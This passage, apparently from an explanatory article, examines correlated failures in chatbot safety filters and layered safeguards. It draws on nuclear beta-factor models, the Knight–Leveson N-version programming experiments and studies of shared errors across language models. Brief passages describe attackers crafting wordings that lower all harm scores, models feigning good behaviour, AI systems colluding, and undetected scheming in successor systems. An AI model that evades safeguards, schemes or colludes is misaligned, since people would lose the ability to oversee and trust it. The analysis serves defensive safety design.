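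A full test would keep the chatbot, the harm scores and the total permitted harm the same, and change only how the developer chooses the thresholds. For five harms, the developer might allow at most 2% of requests, in a fixed mix of harmless and risky ones, to lead to a reply that breaks the limit on any harm. Reviewers would rate 10,000 unfiltered replies for all five harms. The developer would then set the thresholds in four ways.

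| Method | How to set the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Union bound | Let each filter, taken alone, miss harm in 0.4% of cases |
| Independence | Let each filter, taken alone, miss harm in 0.403% of cases |
| Joint calibration | Start from the union-bound thresholds and loosen them together until 2% of cases lead to a harmful reply |
| Shuffled errors | Do the same after shuffling each score's errors among replies with similar true levels of that harm |

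As before, the union bound and the independence assumption give practically the same thresholds. Comparing the independence assumption with joint calibration shows how many refusals the developer could avoid by tuning the filters together.

Joint tuning can help for reasons other than correlated errors. For example, the crime filter may catch a violent reply that the violence filter misses. The test therefore needs the shuffled data. Shuffling preserves each score's accuracy and leaves the true harms unchanged, but it breaks the link between the errors, so any difference between the last two methods comes from dependence between errors.

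The thresholds from the real data could be looser or stricter than those from the shuffled data. A reply that is both violent and criminal gets through only if both filters miss it, and correlated errors make that more likely. If there are many such replies, the real data would give stricter thresholds, and assuming independent errors would have made the filters too loose.

The developer would next apply all four sets of thresholds to new prompts and count both refusals and harmful replies. The harmless prompts should include ordinary requests as well as ones that look dangerous. Blocks by the filters should be counted separately from the model's own refusals, which the thresholds don't control. Searching for refusal phrases isn't a reliable enough way to count refusals. Over all of Jordan's prompts, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model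 often opens with a refusal and then answers.

Ten thousand new harmless prompts would be enough to detect a modest effect. If joint calibration let the chatbot answer 150 more of them, the refusal rate would fall by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.24 points. The harm rate has to stay within 2% on the new prompts too, or the lower refusal rate may simply reflect weaker protection.

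In the last stage, people try to get harmful replies past each set of thresholds, with equal time and resources. The guarantees for both MultiRisk and high-confidence Safe RLHF depend on new prompts resembling the old ones, and attackers look for prompts that don't. They may find wordings that lower all five scores at once, or only the one that matters for their request. If attackers get much more harm past the jointly calibrated filters than past the separate ones, the developer has a reason to keep the wider margins even if ordinary users would be just as safe without them.

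## Counting layered safeguards as independent

So far, assuming independence has mostly made systems too cautious, because breaking any one limit counted as a failure. With layered safeguards, harm gets through only if every layer misses it, so the same assumption makes a system look much safer than it is, as it did for senior tranches. Nuclear and software engineers encountered this problem decades before chatbots had filters.

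### A tenth of the misses from one cause

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. For example, two backup pumps may both fail because the same crew serviced both of them wrongly. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which comes from the nuclear industry. It splits each component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause, and the rest is independent. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains, the model assumes that the shared cause makes every component in the group fail at once. The probability that all n components fail is then about

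βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Each of the chatbot's three safeguards described earlier misses 5% of harmful requests. Suppose a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, such as slang that none of the three learned. Then 0.5% of harmful requests get past all three safeguards because of the shared cause, and another 0.009% get past by chance. The total is about 0.51%, or one harmful request in 200, which is some 40 times the 0.0125% found by multiplying the three miss rates as if they were independent.

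| Safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

The fourth safeguard adds almost nothing, because the shared cause keeps the chance that all the safeguards miss at 0.5% or higher. Checking the safeguards in pairs might not raise concern, since misses by any two have a correlation of only about 0.1.

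Nuclear engineers estimate β from records of past failures. A chatbot's designer usually has no such records, so the 10% here is only an illustration. Even a β of 1% would raise the joint miss rate to about 0.06%, five times the independent figure. The model is also crude, because it assumes a shared cause defeats all three safeguards, when a real one might defeat only two. More detailed models allow for that but need more data.

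### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Software engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

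Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The specification described a small anti-missile system that reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

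The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If failures were independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same case would be

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does, both calculated from the programs' separate failure rates. Those rates imply about 127 such cases in a million. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed together. To test whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

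z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of shared failures and n is the number of cases. This gives the excess in standard deviations. A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and the result was 100.5.

The shared faults were mostly misunderstandings rather than typing errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't fully explain them.

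Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity, that the programs came from a class project with too little testing, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000 cases, well below the failure rates the critics had published for their own experiments, though they conceded that one of those comparisons may be unfair. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, which also rejected independence. Better development might still reduce shared faults, but Knight and Leveson objected that no one had shown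 this in a controlled experiment.

They also did not conclude that voting is useless. In their data, a majority of three programs failed about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single program, a roughly 17-fold reduction. Multiplying the separate failure rates as if they were independent gives a majority failure rate of about 0.0001%, a reduction of more than 600-fold. A designer who relied on that calculation would get a real benefit from voting but greatly overstate it.

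### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programmers who never meet can still fail together, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide the standard explanation. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. One version fails with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs. Two versions both fail with probability

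E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the figure that independence would give. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. The two versions fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated across inputs because some inputs are harder than others for every version.

Suppose 1% of harmful requests are hard, and each of the three safeguards misses half of those and about 4.5% of the rest, so that each misses 5% overall. All three then miss 0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × 0.045³, or about 0.13% of harmful requests, which is 11 times the figure if their misses were independent.

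Under this model, redundancy can't do better than independence, because the extra term is a variance, which can't be negative. Redundancy can do better if the designer builds the versions using methods that tend to produce failures on different inputs. The extra term is then the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. This is the theoretical case for deliberate diversity rather than relying on separate teams to produce it.

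### Language models share mistakes too

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of the 23 models attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 opening tests. Of these, 27 never failed in the million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

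That ratio, 3.7, understates the dependence. One very unreliable program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, independence predicts about 30, but the remaining programs failed together on at least 419 cases. The main cause was a single geometry mistake. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' tools made this mistake.

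Voting also helped here, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. But more than half of the single-program failures came from that one bad program, which is easy to outvote. Most of the trios that did fail seem to have failed about 419 times, because at least two members had the same mistake.

The gain is similarly limited on a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Taking the majority result from five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independence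 would have given. Changing the programming language or the prompt's wording made much less difference than changing the model. Shared failures were also more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, which redundancy is often meant to cover.

For a panel of judges, one number summarises the loss. If n judges' errors all have correlation r, the panel is worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

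independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

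Better models don't solve the problem by themselves. In a larger set of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so joint failures may still become rarer, but not as rare as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

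Mixing model families is a common remedy for shared errors, but Gorbett and colleagues found that it helps little. With one method of reading the models' judgements, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the other method, mixing families raised the rate slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Mixing lowered the correlation between the models' errors, but correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' separate error rates. On average, a second model disagreed with only about 40% of the better model's mistakes.

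Chen's results suggest that something like a beta factor applies. Even a Clayton copula, which allows for joint extremes, predicted that all 67 models would fail on only 2.6% of the mathematics problems, half the observed rate. Chen concludes that some problems cause every model to fail.

These studies covered exam questions, judgements and short programs, and several used models that were no longer the best available. None measured the safeguard layers around a single chatbot. Those layers often share a base model, training examples and a written policy, so their misses could overlap more than those of rival companies' models. But the layers also do different jobs on different text, which might reduce the overlap.

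### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers apply the same layered reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of 10 billion cases if they were independent, and in one of ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this example to argue that the field should study which techniques share failure modes, or conditions under which they have a real chance of failing.

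They compare seven techniques against seven such conditions:

- safety costs more than developers will pay;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, spreads to other behaviour;
- checking work is not much easier than doing it;
- a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

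| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People's ratings train the model | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the model using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
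| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new model learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to adopt, and they have almost the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training match on all seven conditions, and human feedback differs only in leaving no room for AIs to collude. Combining these three may therefore add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only weakness they share is the last condition, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

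The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some ratings are open to dispute. For instance, they rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to feigned good behaviour or collusion in their table, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, two techniques can share a weakness and still seldom fail on the same occasion, so the comparison doesn't provide a correlation or a β. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which developers would normally count among their layers. It is most useful as a list of shared causes to investigate.

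### Ten papers and one assumption

Separate pieces of evidence that a system is safe can also fail together. In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to align their successors. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if each research paper is correct within its stated uncertainty and no agent is sabotaging the work.

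In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the new system isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers and that, if the theory is right, each paper doubles the odds against scheming. Ten independent papers would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%, some 50 times higher. Another hundred papers built on the same theory would barely lower that chance, just as a fourth safeguard barely lowered the joint miss rate.

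Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation: agents with the same weights and training, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that shares assumptions and methods. Human research already has shared reviewer biases, assumptions and methods, but they expect automation to make matters worse by adding near-identical agents and producing far more papers to combine. They have not measured this effect, and no one yet knows how large it would be. They mention a possible remedy in Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how each conclusion depends on others and attach probabilities to the links, but a network can only include assumptions that someone has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement.

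### Getting diversity that counts

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers build in diversity deliberately, by looking for ways components could fail together and changing the design to remove them. A chatbot's designer can do the same by listing what the safeguards share, such as the base model, the training examples, the reviewers who labelled them, the languages covered and the definition of harm. Each shared item is a possible common cause of failure. Training one filter on separately collected examples, or sending a sample of conversations to human reviewers, removes some of these causes, but buying a second filter from another company may remove none.

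A safeguard whose misses are less correlated with those of an existing safeguard can still be a worse addition if it misses more requests. Suppose the designer wants to add a second safeguard to one that misses 5% of harmful requests. One candidate also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first safeguard's. Another misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formula for two yes-or-no failures, the first pair lets through 1.7% of harmful requests and the second lets through 1.8%. The designer should therefore compare joint miss rates rather than correlations.

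To measure them, the designer has to run every safeguard on the same harmful requests. In normal use, the reply filter never sees a request that the prompt filter has already stopped, so operating records can't show how often the two would have missed together. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected under independence, which for two safeguards is

F₁F₂/T,

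where F₁ and F₂ are their separate failure counts and T is the number of tests. With 10,000 requests and 500 misses each, independence predicts 25 shared misses. A β of 10% would produce about 70, more than nine standard deviations too many. The designer should also count the requests that all three miss. There would be about 51 of these, compared with one under independence.

The next step is to read those 51 requests and look for a cause. If most are in one language, that language is the problem, and the safeguards may be close to independent on everything else. Nogueira and colleagues similarly analysed ordinary and extreme inputs separately, then inspected the faulty code by hand, and found that failures with different patterns often had the same root cause. The designer has to retest on new requests after any fix and whenever an update changes something the safeguards share.

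Tests can disprove independence much more easily than they can prove it. If β is 10%, a test of a thousand harmful requests would produce about five joint misses, which is usually enough to expose the error. To support the claimed rate of 0.0125%, the designer would need about 24,000 representative requests without a joint miss. For the rates that aviation demands, around one failure in a billion hours, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

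### Too cautious and overconfident at once

A chatbot can have five harm limits, none of which it may break, and three safeguards, which must all fail before harm gets through. The table applies the beta-factor model to the limits and to the safeguards, with the same share of failures coming from a common cause in each case.

| Share of failures from a common cause | Any of five limits fails (2% each) | All three safeguards miss (5% each) |
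|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.0125% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| All | 2% | 5% |

If half of the failures have a common cause but the designer assumes that none do, the designer overstates the risk of breaking a limit by about 60%, and so sets wider margins and makes the AI refuse more harmless requests than the target requires. The designer also understates the rate at which harm gets past the safeguards by a factor of 200.

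The two mistakes don't cancel, because wider margins block replies whose estimated harm is close to the limit, while a misreading shared by the safeguards can make a harmful reply score far below it. If a reply's true harm is 0.6 and the misreading lowers its score by 0.5, the reply scores 0.1 and passes whether the threshold is 0.235 or 0.245. The stricter threshold still blocks ordinary users' requests that score 0.24.

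If only a tenth of failures have a common cause, correcting the limits changes the estimated risk by less than a tenth. A designer with time for only one measurement should therefore count how often all the safeguards fail together before trying to narrow any margin.
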